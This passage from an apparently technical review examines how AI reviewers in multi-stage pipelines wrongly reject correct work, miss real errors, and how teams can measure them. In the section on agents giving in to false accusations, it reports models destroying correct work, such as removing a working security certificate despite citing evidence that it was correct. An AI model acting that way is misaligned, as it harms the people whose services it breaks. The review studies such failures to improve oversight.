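Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same accounting with two rates, which correspond to *r*·*f* and *q*·*d*. Review raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it repairs is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the share of correct answers it ruins, where *a* is the accuracy before review. This multiplier is 3 when *a* is 75% and 19 when *a* is 95%. Self-review ruined 5.8% of the correct answers in the pilot. At 95% starting accuracy, that rate would ruin about 5.5% of all answers. Only 5% would have been wrong before review, so accuracy would fall even if the producer repaired every one of them.

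Repeating the review wouldn't help. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the rates stay constant, repeated correction moves accuracy towards a fixed level, whatever the starting point. For the pilot's self-review, that level is the break-even point of about 76%, so more rounds would lower the accuracy of a producer that starts at 95%.

In practice, the rates are unlikely to stay constant. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, perhaps because the stronger model's remaining errors were harder to correct. If so, *f* falls as accuracy rises, and the break-even point is lower than 76%. But a better model may make fewer false rejections when it reviews its own work.

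The rates also depend on which models work together and what information each one is given. Reitich showed Llama 3.2 a Mistral model's solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and asked it to solve the problems again. Llama corrected 32 of its wrong answers but changed 114 correct ones to wrong ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and made 10 correct ones wrong. A team therefore can't assume that another team's rates apply to its own pipeline.

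### Low damage does not prove that a reviewer is safe

Self-review did little damage in the pilot, mainly because the producer kept its answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections. The three answers it changed all became wrong. The same reviewer could do much more harm with a producer that changes its answers more often after a rejection. If the producer had changed all 18 answers to wrong ones, accuracy would have fallen from 52% to 43%.

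The other family's reviewer did no damage, but it made only one false rejection, which the producer ignored, so there is very little evidence that it is harmless. If it actually led the producer to ruin 2% of correct answers, a sample of 52 correct answers would still show no damage about 35% of the time. At that damage rate and a starting accuracy of 95%, the pipeline would gain 1.25 points from repairs and lose 1.9 from damage, so the reviewer would make it slightly worse.

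### Correct critiques that change nothing

A producer that ignores false rejections may ignore justified ones too. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising review on 4,181 olympiad problems, with the same open-weight model in every role. In the first, a planner, a solver and a reviewer worked in sequence, and the solver received the reviewer's critique as advice. In the second, three equal agents discussed a shared answer, and all three had to approve it before submission.

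| | Pipeline with a reviewer | Group of three |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved at the first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but its critiques had less effect. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one. A producer that acts on more critiques raises both *f* and *d* in the formula. The group gave up more correct answers after false alarms than the pipeline did, but still solved more problems overall.

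This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of acting on critiques, because the two designs also differ in who sees the answer and who must approve it. The group used about 616,000 tokens per problem, compared with 400,000 for the pipeline. Both did much better than a single agent, which solved 57.4% at the first submission. The benefit came almost entirely from the harder problems. On the two easiest levels, where there were few errors to repair, collaboration added at most about 2 points.

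Yang and colleagues also tried to make the solver more responsive to its reviewer. When they required it to acknowledge each critique in words, the share of useful critiques that changed the answer fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and final accuracy after retries fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. When they instead placed the critique directly in the solver's working context, final accuracy rose to 86.3%, even though the share of useful critiques that changed the answer fell to 22.7%. The small gain in accuracy therefore can't come simply from the solver following more of the advice.

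### Changes that do not repair the error

Even when review or debate changes an answer, the new answer is often wrong. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied five models on mathematics and science questions. Either three agents debated for five rounds, or a single agent reviewed and revised its own answer. Across the 14 combinations of model, test and method in the main analysis, 53% to 94% of changed answers were wrong after the change.

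The study by Nilayam and colleagues counts any changed answer as a "detection", even if the model had not found an error or the change made a correct answer wrong. These figures therefore don't measure how often a repair fails. The study reports that under 2% of all changes were to correct answers, but its results imply far more. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed 126 of about 582, and 43 of the new answers were correct. Accuracy still fell by 2 points, or about 12 answers, so roughly 55 of the changes must have made a correct answer wrong. Unreadable answers could account for part of the fall, but not for such a large gap between the reported rate and the results.

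Accuracy can also rise when most revisions are wrong. When GPT-4.1 agents debated competition mathematics problems, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, but accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Most answers were wrong at the start, so there were relatively few correct ones to lose. Part of the gain probably came from majority voting among the agents.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

False rejections are common when a reviewer judges code only by reading it. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired a correct program with a faulty one for each of more than 700 small programming tasks. Five models judged whether each program met its written requirement, without running it. One prompt asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was no. The table shows the share of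 correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, one of the three benchmarks.

| Reviewer | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

The most elaborate prompt led to more false rejections than the simplest one for all five models. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects. Stricter prompts caught some additional faults but also rejected many more correct programs. On a larger benchmark, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix cut the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

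Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by their main argument. In almost half (48.2%), the argument was that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example input that would show the error. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13.2% on a nonexistent error at a boundary value, and 11.7% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

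Whether the reviewer gives its verdict or its reasoning first may matter as much as the length of its answer. These prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation could only justify a decision the model had already made. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests reviewers of chip design code, also found that they rarely missed faults but routinely rejected correct code. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict improved those reviewers more than any other change tested.

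Jin and Chen's five models are now more than a year old, and a reviewer that can run the code has better evidence. But developers also get unwanted criticism from AI reviewers in everyday work. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews from CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer. The most common reasons were that the reported problem didn't exist (43.3% of rejections) and that the developers had made the design choice on purpose (23.7%).

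### Agents that give in to false accusations

The producer in Tanveer's pilot ignored most false rejections, but agents that can change files and services often act on them. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks in which the work was already correct when it was blamed, in a message or a file, for a later problem. The agent had records that supported its work, but the facts needed to settle the matter were in a system it couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. The study measured harm by running a fixed set of later events on the final state and counting a run as damaging if any of them failed.

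In one task, a manager blamed a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable the site's secure connections. It removed the certificate anyway, and the connections stopped working. Three other models left the certificate in place and asked the provider to check.

Across 14 models running in Claude Code, the share of runs that damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. It was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In more than half of its damaging runs, Claude Opus 5 cited the evidence that supported the existing work before damaging it. The coding tool also affected the rate, which for Grok 4.5 was 27.3% in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode.

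These accusations were designed to be hard to check, and some came from people in authority or from the project's own instructions. An ordinary reviewer's false rejection may be easier to refute. But a rejection without evidence is similarly hard for the producer to check, and a wrong change here can break a working service as well as an answer.

### Require a reproducible failure

The most direct way to reduce false rejections is to require the reviewer to show the failure. For code, that means an input, the expected result and the actual result. For a document, it means the passage that the work contradicts.

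Agreement between reviewers can't replace a test. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents, including some whose job was to attack the claim, endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, and a single test refuted the claim.

Jin and Chen built a filter that checks rejections by running code. When a reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests written by a model:

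1. If both versions pass and behave in the same way, the fix was unnecessary, so the filter overturns the rejection.
2. If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also overturns the rejection.
3. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
4. If both fail, the filter returns to the benchmark's tests and asks for a new judgement, up to twice. If that doesn't settle the matter, the rejection stands.

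The average false-rejection rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, and from 69.0% to 28.9% and from 51.0% to 24.0% on the other two benchmarks. The filter let through slightly more faulty programs in most cases. It also relies partly on the benchmark's own tests, which a working pipeline usually doesn't have, so the improvement there would probably be smaller.

An evidence rule can also protect the producer. Mao and colleagues told two models, in four coding tools, not to undo verified work without new, checkable evidence. This cut the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. The share fell to 11.9% when the software blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action. It fell to 10.8% when the software blocked actions only if the agent seemed to be giving in, though this version relied on the benchmark's own warning signals. Every accusation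 in the benchmark was false, so the results don't show how often these rules would block a necessary repair.

An evidence rule makes a reviewer miss real faults that it can't reproduce. Suppose the rule halved self-review's recall in Tanveer's pilot but cut the false-rejection rate from 35% to 5%, with the other rates unchanged. At a starting accuracy of 95%, review would then lower accuracy by 0.3 points instead of 4.5. At 52%, it would raise accuracy by about 4.1 points instead of 6, so the rule is most useful where the work is already good.

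### Let the producer contest a finding

A producer sometimes knows why an apparent fault is intentional, as the developers who rejected CodeRabbit's suggestions did. If the producer can only obey or ignore a critique, the reviewer never learns the reason. *DIAGPaper* (2026), a system that looks for weaknesses in research papers, lets the producer's side reply through an author agent, which answers each criticism separately with evidence from the paper. The exchange lasts at most three rounds, and the system keeps only criticisms with enough support.

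A reviewer can do harm by confidently dismissing a correct criticism. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system in which one agent reviews code and a second challenges the review. In one case, the first agent approved the code and the second found a real bug. The first agent dismissed the finding with an argument that cited no code, and the final review omitted the bug. This system scored 0.457 on a measure that combines real problems found with false alarms avoided, the lowest of four methods. With instructions revised to prevent such failures, it scored 0.533, the highest.

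The producer should therefore have to meet the same standard as the reviewer. It can change the work, or cite the requirement or test result that shows the work is right. If neither can settle the matter, the case should go to a person. There is no direct evidence yet that this arrangement raises accuracy in a multi-stage pipeline.

### Keep the original until the revision passes

A false rejection does lasting damage only if the pipeline replaces the original output. AuditCoder's rollback rule, described above, prevents this by restoring the old program unless the repair improves the test results.

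A rule that is too cautious also blocks good repairs. In Zhang's study of 29 models, one model chose whether to keep or change its answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. Its accuracy didn't change, because every readable decision either kept the answer or defaulted to keeping it. Zhang also tested rules that use only the first answer to decide whether to attempt a revision. With Qwen2.5-7B on reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while a selective rule raised it to 86.0%. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the selective rule left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, because the records don't confirm that the data used to build the rules were separate from the test data.

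The check on the revision also has to be independent of the reviewer's original complaint. Suppose the refund table correctly gives the cap as $500, but a reviewer misreads the policy and reports that it should be $50. The producer changes the table, and the reviewer approves the new version because it resolves the complaint. Comparing both versions with the policy sentence that states the cap would show that the original was right.

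## Which real errors get past a reviewer?

Rules that protect correct work from false rejections can increase false acceptances. False acceptances are harder to notice because the producer has no complaint to dispute and the work moves on. In the documented cases, the reviewer didn't test the faulty behaviour, lacked information it needed, worked from damaged evidence, or shared a blind spot with the producer. Some work also has no test that could show whether it is correct.

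### Faults that reading doesn't reveal

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) had eight models judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, then compared their verdicts with test results. The models saw the code and a description of the task, but couldn't run the code.

The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 50% of the wrong Java methods and 35% of the wrong Python functions. It also rejected 54% of the correct Python functions, compared with 28% of the correct Java methods, so the lower acceptance rate for wrong Python code reflects a greater tendency to reject Python rather than a better understanding of it.

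To find the causes, Crupi and colleagues took 15 false acceptances from each model and labelled them by hand:

- In 37%, the model overlooked wrong behaviour. For example, the description asked for a check for missing values and the code had none.
- In 32%, the model lacked context. It didn't know that the function had to use a particular object from elsewhere in the project.
- In 27%, the requirements were ambiguous. Crupi and colleagues don't count these as real failures of the judge.

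Each cause needs a different remedy. Running the code on a missing value exposes the first fault, access to the whole project helps with the second, and an ambiguous requirement should go to a person.

The percentages are only a rough guide. The sample gives all eight models equal weight, although several judged little better than chance, and all eight are now several generations old.

Missing context alone doesn't explain the poor results. Crupi and colleagues found that the models judged about as badly on the 138 tasks that needed nothing from outside the standard library as they did on the full set. So even a reviewer with access to the whole project has reason to run the code.

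The same study shows that some faults are much easier to catch than others. The researchers took 332 correct programs that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted, and introduced a bug into each with one small automatic change. Both models rejected at least 88% of the altered programs, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. Yet GPT-4-turbo had missed a third to a half of the mistakes in the main test. Planted bugs may be easier to catch because they can leave an odd-looking line, which a forgotten requirement does not.

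The catch rate was also high partly because GPT-4-turbo tended to reject programs whether or not they had errors. When the researchers rewrote the correct programs without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming a variable, it rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python ones.

### Readable output from damaged evidence

A well-formed output can rest on evidence that has lost important information. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* tested this in August 2026 with a pipeline that ran on GLM-5.2. Each of the 60 cases, based on consumer complaints about financial companies, went through three stages: a decision, an audit of the decision and its evidence, and an escalation stage meant to recover from any problem.

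Each case came in a clean version and three damaged ones. One was a summary that left out details, another lacked required items, and the third contained conflicting or distracting material. In the table, an output is readable if software could extract all the required fields. The last three columns cover only readable outputs.

| Evidence | Readable decisions | Audits that flagged damage | Audits marked as false assurance | Cases recovered at escalation |
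|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30 of 59 | – | – | – |
| Details lost in a summary | 51 of 60 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 0 of 43 |
| Required items missing | 35 of 60 | 41 of 41 | 2 of 41 | 0 of 32 |
| Conflicting material | 46 of 58 | 52 of 52 | 1 of 52 | 0 of 37 |

A check of the format alone would have rated the damaged evidence above the clean evidence. The experiment doesn't establish why, but a shorter packet may be easier to turn into a structured answer. The clean cases also did unusually badly, with only 17 of the 60 getting through all three stages, so the readable share had plenty of room to rise.

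The audit flagged the damage every time, but six of the 141 audits were also marked for false assurance. The larger problem was that the escalation stage that followed recovered none of the 112 damaged cases for which it produced readable output. The study didn't test a version that could retrieve the missing evidence or ask a person. Without either ability, a later stage can detect a gap but not fill it, so the finding has to go back to a stage that has access to the source.

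These results depend on GLM-5.2's own reports of detection, false assurance and recovery, which nobody checked independently. Stopping may be the right response when essential facts are missing, but the study would count this as a failure to recover. The zeros therefore don't mean that the pipeline acted wrongly in every case.

### A review packet that omits the published claim

A reviewer can also have good evidence but not the statement it most needs to compare with that evidence. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory*, describe a system that turns public records into datasets for testing prediction methods. In November 2026 it published 14 datasets in about 82 hours, at an estimated running cost of $2.74 each, without a person approving them one by one. It works as follows:

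1. A model searches for a source and proposes what to predict, for which cases, and from what information.
2. In a separate task, a model writes the code that builds the dataset.
3. A temporary machine runs the code. Ordinary software checks the files and labels, and looks for answers that have leaked into the input data.
4. A reviewer reads the task description, the complete code and short reports on the source, the licence and the test results. It can also consult the publisher's documentation. It returns *accept*, *repair* or *reject* with specific findings, but can't waive a failed software check.
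5. After a *repair* verdict, the model revises the code, and the checks and the review run again. The system allows up to four such returns before it sets the dataset aside.

The reviewer objected often. It accepted 14 datasets, but also asked for repairs 21 times and rejected two candidates.

One of the 14 cases involves US government research grants to small firms. The task is to predict whether a firm's first grant, called Phase I, leads to a larger Phase II grant from the same agency within four fiscal years. According to the published description, "no outcome field is used to select rows". But the code checked those four years for later grants and removed any firm that had one of unknown phase, so the choice of firms in the dataset depended on future information.

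A forecaster who has just seen a firm's first grant can't know whether to leave that firm out, so accuracy on this dataset may not carry over to real forecasts. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka haven't measured the effect.

The reviewer had the complete code and instructions to compare it with the rules for choosing firms. But its packet contained only part of the dataset's description and lacked the full published statement about selection. Although it noticed that the code removed firms, the reviewer wrote "Population matches the rule" and accepted the dataset with no findings.

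A later review compared the published statement with the code and found the contradiction. It used Claude Fable 5.2, whereas the factory used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so either the better packet or the different model could explain why it found the contradiction. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka suggest giving the reviewer the complete selection rules and having it match each rule to the code. They haven't tested this, and it might not have been enough, because the original reviewer had seen the filter and considered it acceptable.

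Other agents completed prediction experiments on all 12 datasets in the evaluation, including this one, and that didn't reveal the error either. The later review also raised concerns about several other datasets. In one on medical devices, for example, a recall without a date could count as no recall. The number of sound datasets remains unknown.

A reviewer therefore needs both the original task and the exact text that readers will receive. If another stage writes the description after the review, the pipeline publishes that description unchecked.

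### Why a second reviewer may miss the same error

A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of wrong outputs, and an error gets through only when both miss it. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of wrong outputs get through. If they miss the same errors, 20% still get through.

For cases in between, let *m* be the miss rate of each reviewer and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. The share of wrong outputs that both miss is

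*m*² + *ρ*·*m*·(1 − *m*).

With *m* at 20%, this gives:

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Errors that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Two reviewers' misses can correlate even when the reviewers are very different, because some errors are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose half the wrong outputs contain an obvious fault that each reviewer misses 5% of the time, and the other half contain a subtle fault that each misses 35% of the time. Each reviewer then misses 20% of the errors overall. If their misses were independent, 4% of the errors would get past both. But even if their misses are independent within each type of fault, 6.25% get past both, and almost all of these are subtle.

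Giving different models the same material has the same effect. Ten models given the refund table but not the shop's policy would have no evidence against the $50 cap.

A second reviewer also adds false rejections if either one can send work back. Two independent reviewers that each reject 5% of correct outputs would together reject 9.75%.

### Is a different model a better second reviewer?

There is some evidence that a model repeats its own mistakes. paddo had several models redo real changes from a working codebase and graded the results with the tests for the original fix. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four of its runs, each at a different level of reasoning effort, but Claude Sonnet never left it out in 80 runs. On another change, every model failed.

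These are a few selected examples of coding mistakes, so they don't give a value for *ρ*. A reviewer might still recognise a mistake that the same model would make as a producer.

A model could also accept its own errors because it favours its own work. In the Java test by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo's acceptance rate for its own methods was 41 percentage points higher than the share that were correct, compared with 19 to 35 points higher for methods by the other models. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers classed the effect as negligible, and the other capable judges showed no such bias.

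A different model doesn't necessarily catch more errors when it works alone. In Tanveer's pilot, the reviewer from another family found fewer wrong answers than self-review did, though it also made far fewer false rejections. The relevant measure for a second reviewer is how many errors it catches that the first one missed.

The logs that paddo published come closest to measuring this in everyday work. After Claude reviews a change, a second model (Codex, Grok or Gemini) reviews it too, and Claude then checks the second model's findings against the code. The logs contain 51 of these second reviews between September 20 and October 27, 2026. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after the payment service timed out, and another let a user read someone else's files.

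The 29 out of 51 is weak evidence about how much a different model adds, for several reasons:

- The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found one. Repeated reviews of the same change aren't separate trials.
- The developer sometimes altered the code between the two reviews, so some of the bugs were new and Claude hadn't missed them.
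- Claude ran at medium effort, and a stronger setting might have found more.
- Claude decided which findings were real, and a small model extracted the counts from the reports. The developer checked only a sample.
- There was no comparison with a second review by Claude. Some of the bugs may have come to light because someone looked again, whatever the model.

About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, so a team that adds another model also needs a way to check its objections. The logs are a reason to try a different model, particularly for serious risks such as payments and access to private data, but they don't show that it would find serious bugs in 57% of the changes another team's reviewer accepts.

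### Work that no test can settle

A reviewer often can't run a research plan, as it could a program, before deciding whether to approve it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge such plans. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

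The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored both proposals with strong confidence and rated one at least two points higher than the other. A model sees both and has to identify the one the researcher preferred.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the label on 60% of the pairs, and the weakest on about 41%. Random choice would agree on 50%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance.

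Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that experienced researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. They compared the labels with scores by researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. For 50 of the pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and those scores matched the labels 83% of the time.

Models that do well on other work don't necessarily do well here. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the top models on general agent tests.

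The models' errors came partly from sensitivity to the order of the proposals. Swapping the order changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. A reviewer can partly correct for this by judging each pair in both orders, but the scores were still low when Baig and colleagues averaged the two orders.

The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question behind it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with the label on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it agreed on about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

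A reviewer still needs the original task, because an audit has to establish whether the work meets the request. The researchers in this benchmark instead judged whether the proposal was good research. A reviewer can accept a poor plan because it fits the request well.

The benchmark measures agreement with experts' opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which research succeeded, so it doesn't measure whether the experts were right. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Their agreement was clearly above chance only for judgements that were both revised after discussion and held with strong confidence. The models had no discussion partner. More reasoning helped Fable 5, whose score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest setting.

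*rTaste* (2026) uses actual results instead. Agents proposed small experiments based on a recent paper and forecast their results, and the study compared these forecasts with the outcome of every proposal. The forecasts were better than a base rate, but the agents' own reading and search did not measurably improve on the same model acting as a judge.

Models do much better at research when the results are easy to check. *TasteVal* (2026) gave models eight AI research problems that required designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results. With 40 hours on a graphics processor, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the baseline set by 24 human experts. However, the problems were already chosen, so the comparison with *TASTE* doesn't isolate the effect of having results to check. Running a small trial before approval, when the plan allows one, gives the reviewer a result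 to judge. An expensive or irreversible plan that can't be tested this way needs an expert's approval as well as the reviewer's.

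## How can a team measure whether its own reviewer works?

A team can measure its reviewer only on work the team can check independently, such as code with a good test suite or reports whose figures someone has verified. Published rates are a poor substitute because they depend on the producer, the reviewer and the tasks. The team can first have the reviewer judge a fixed set of outputs, some of them wrong, and then compare complete pipeline runs with and without the reviewer.

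### Building the test set

1. Save the work. Run the pipeline on a sample of real tasks and keep every stage's artifact, so that every reviewer judges the same frozen outputs.
2. Find the natural failures. Apply a success test that neither the producer nor the reviewer can see.
3. Plant faults. Copy a correct run, introduce one error at one stage, and let the later stages run on it. Do this for every stage.
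4. Add harmless edits. In copies of other correct runs, change something that doesn't matter, such as the order of two fields. A reviewer that rejects these copies may be reacting to the editing.
5. Review everything in random order, in fresh contexts, and more than once. In Song's experiment, the same model with the same instructions found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 planted errors in three separate runs.

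*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) uses a similar design for agents that work with simulated hospital records. It pairs 416 faulty runs with the correct runs they came from and adds 60 harmless edits. Each faulty run has one error of a known type, such as a wrong patient or a dose ten times too high.

The hidden success test needs checking too. Ghafouri removed a required laboratory check from 38 runs, and the benchmark's grader accepted all of them because it didn't examine that step. The opposite mistake occurred in *RTLReviewBench*, where six supposedly faulty chip designs failed their tests only because of how the simulator handled timing. Those six made up half the faults the reviewers had apparently missed.

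### Comparing review with another attempt

For the second part, every version of the pipeline starts from the same saved first outputs:

| Version | What happens to the first output |
|---|---|
| No review | The pipeline keeps it. |
| Plain retry | The pipeline tries again without a reviewer, up to the same average cost as full review. |
| Verdict only | A rejection triggers another attempt, but the producer doesn't see the critique. |
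| Full review | The producer receives the critique and revises the work. |

Comparing full review with plain retry shows whether the reviewer is worth its cost. The optional verdict-only version shows whether the critique helps beyond prompting another attempt.

The plain-retry version needs a rule for choosing among its attempts, such as keeping the first one that passes the pipeline's ordinary checks. The rule mustn't use the hidden test, because the reviewer doesn't have access to it either.

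*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) shows why plain retries are a useful baseline. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions about European statistics, three times each. With one attempt, it got 46 of 90 answers right. With up to three attempts, it got 69 right, whether the system sent error messages after each failure or just repeated the original request. Without the plain retries for comparison, the error messages would have seemed to add almost 26 percentage points.

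A critique can also help for reasons other than its accuracy. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested agents that act by writing programs and reports that, with the same limit on retries, guidance matched to the failure rescued 85.3% of failed runs, compared with 68.3% for plain retries. Guidance for a different kind of failure rescued 86.1%. A team could therefore check whether its reviewer's diagnoses matter by adding a test condition in which the producer receives a critique of some other failure.

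The budget should cover whatever is scarce in practice, including time. In *LoopSkill*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three coding systems 30 minutes per task and judged the results with a hidden test. An ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20 tasks, and a version with an independent reviewer solved 11 of 19. A third version, which also required strict checks of every handoff, solved 7 of 19. The samples are too small to show that review did harm, and the researchers cut the experiment short after seeing interim results. But time spent on review left less time for the work, which a test without a time limit would not have shown.

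### What to record

- recall for each kind of fault and each stage, with planted and natural failures kept separate
- the false-rejection rate on correct outputs, including the harmless edits
- whether the reviewer named the real fault and the right stage
- what each rejection led to: a repair, damage, no change or a different error
- reviews that ended without a valid verdict
- the money and time spent, including reruns

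A reviewer with high overall recall can still miss many faults of a particular type. When given the full record of each run, the six models in Ghafouri's study caught 84% of the faults on average, but only 49% of those in which the agent misreported a value from the patient's record.

Recall also means little unless the team measures how often the reviewer flags the correct version of the same run. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the work of a simulated customer-support agent. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in four categories that left the reply unchanged. It couldn't have detected these faults, because it received the same text for the correct runs. It flagged those runs just as often, so subtracting their flag rate from its recall gives zero.

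The team also has to read the reviewer's reasons, since a reviewer can reject faulty work for a fault that isn't there. In *RTLReviewBench*, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. The team knows which stage the reviewer should name for a planted fault. To check the reviewer's answer for a natural failure, the team can correct the named stage and compare the result with a placebo replay.

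Song's scoring counted every finding that didn't match a planted error as a false alarm, even if the reviewer had found a real error that was already there. Someone therefore has to check unexpected findings before the team counts them against the reviewer.

The recorded rates can go into the net-benefit formula to estimate the reviewer's effect at a different starting accuracy.

### Are planted faults easier to find?

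Planted faults can be easier or harder to catch than natural ones, depending on how people make them and which natural faults they are compared with. *RTLReviewBench* compared the two on the same 42 chip designs. Twelve reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural faults (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). The natural faults came from models' own attempts to write the designs, while the planted ones were small automatic changes, such as a swapped operator, which may look out of place, like the planted bugs in the study by Crupi and colleagues.

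Mohammadi's results are similar. A judge that checked every step caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early, but only 6 of 13 natural failures of that general kind. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then replied as if it had resolved the problem, a pattern that the planted faults didn't include. The sample is small, and the same model acted as both agent and judge.

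For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid programmers to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find than natural ones, and more severe on average. But the natural bugs were ones that a person had already noticed. A team that collects its natural failures from complaints will also get only those that someone noticed, so it should apply the hidden test to a random sample of outputs instead.

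Planting a fault can also leave traces that make it easier to locate. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a simple program that uses only word statistics. The program was right more often on planted failures (65.7% vs. 48.1%), but GPT-4.1 was right more often on natural ones (54.5% vs. 20.0%). The type of task may explain part of the reversal, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the others were natural. Still, a combined score could favor the reviewer that is worse on natural failures if enough of the test cases were planted.

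The size of a planted fault also matters. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which covers cloud software, notes that a change that stops a service from starting tests something different from a small defect that lets bad data spread. A pipeline test needs many small defects, like the refund cap of $50, because a team can detect a crash without a reviewer.

### When a failed review counts as approval

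The software around the reviewer can spoil the measurement even if the reviewer's judgement is sound. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, studied this in an October paper about a tool that Xu develops. One company's coding agent completes a task, and another company's agent then comments on the answer. The review counts only if it meets a "contract" with six properties:

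| Property | Failure that the researchers tested or found |
|---|---|
| The reviewer uses a different provider's allowance | Both agents draw on the same allowance |
| The review has a time limit | The reviewer stops reading its input, or someone cancels the review |
| The reviewer can't change files | The reviewer starts with permission to write |
| The reviewer receives the complete input | The input is cut off, with anything from 1% to all but one character delivered |
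| The review contains a usable verdict, and each failure has a named type | The response is empty or malformed, or the reviewer crashes after writing a verdict |
| Every attempt leaves a lasting record | The record doesn't show whether the reviewer's program ended normally |

Three kinds of failed review had passed as complete. In the first, an older version accepted a clean verdict even when only 1% of the input had reached the reviewer. In the second, someone had cancelled the review while the program was shutting down. In the third, the program had produced a well-formed verdict but ended with an error.

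Xu and Chen found the third problem after collecting 25 observations for a new study. Their records didn't show how each reviewer program had ended, so they couldn't tell which observations were affected. They set all 25 aside, along with two unfinished ones, and started over.

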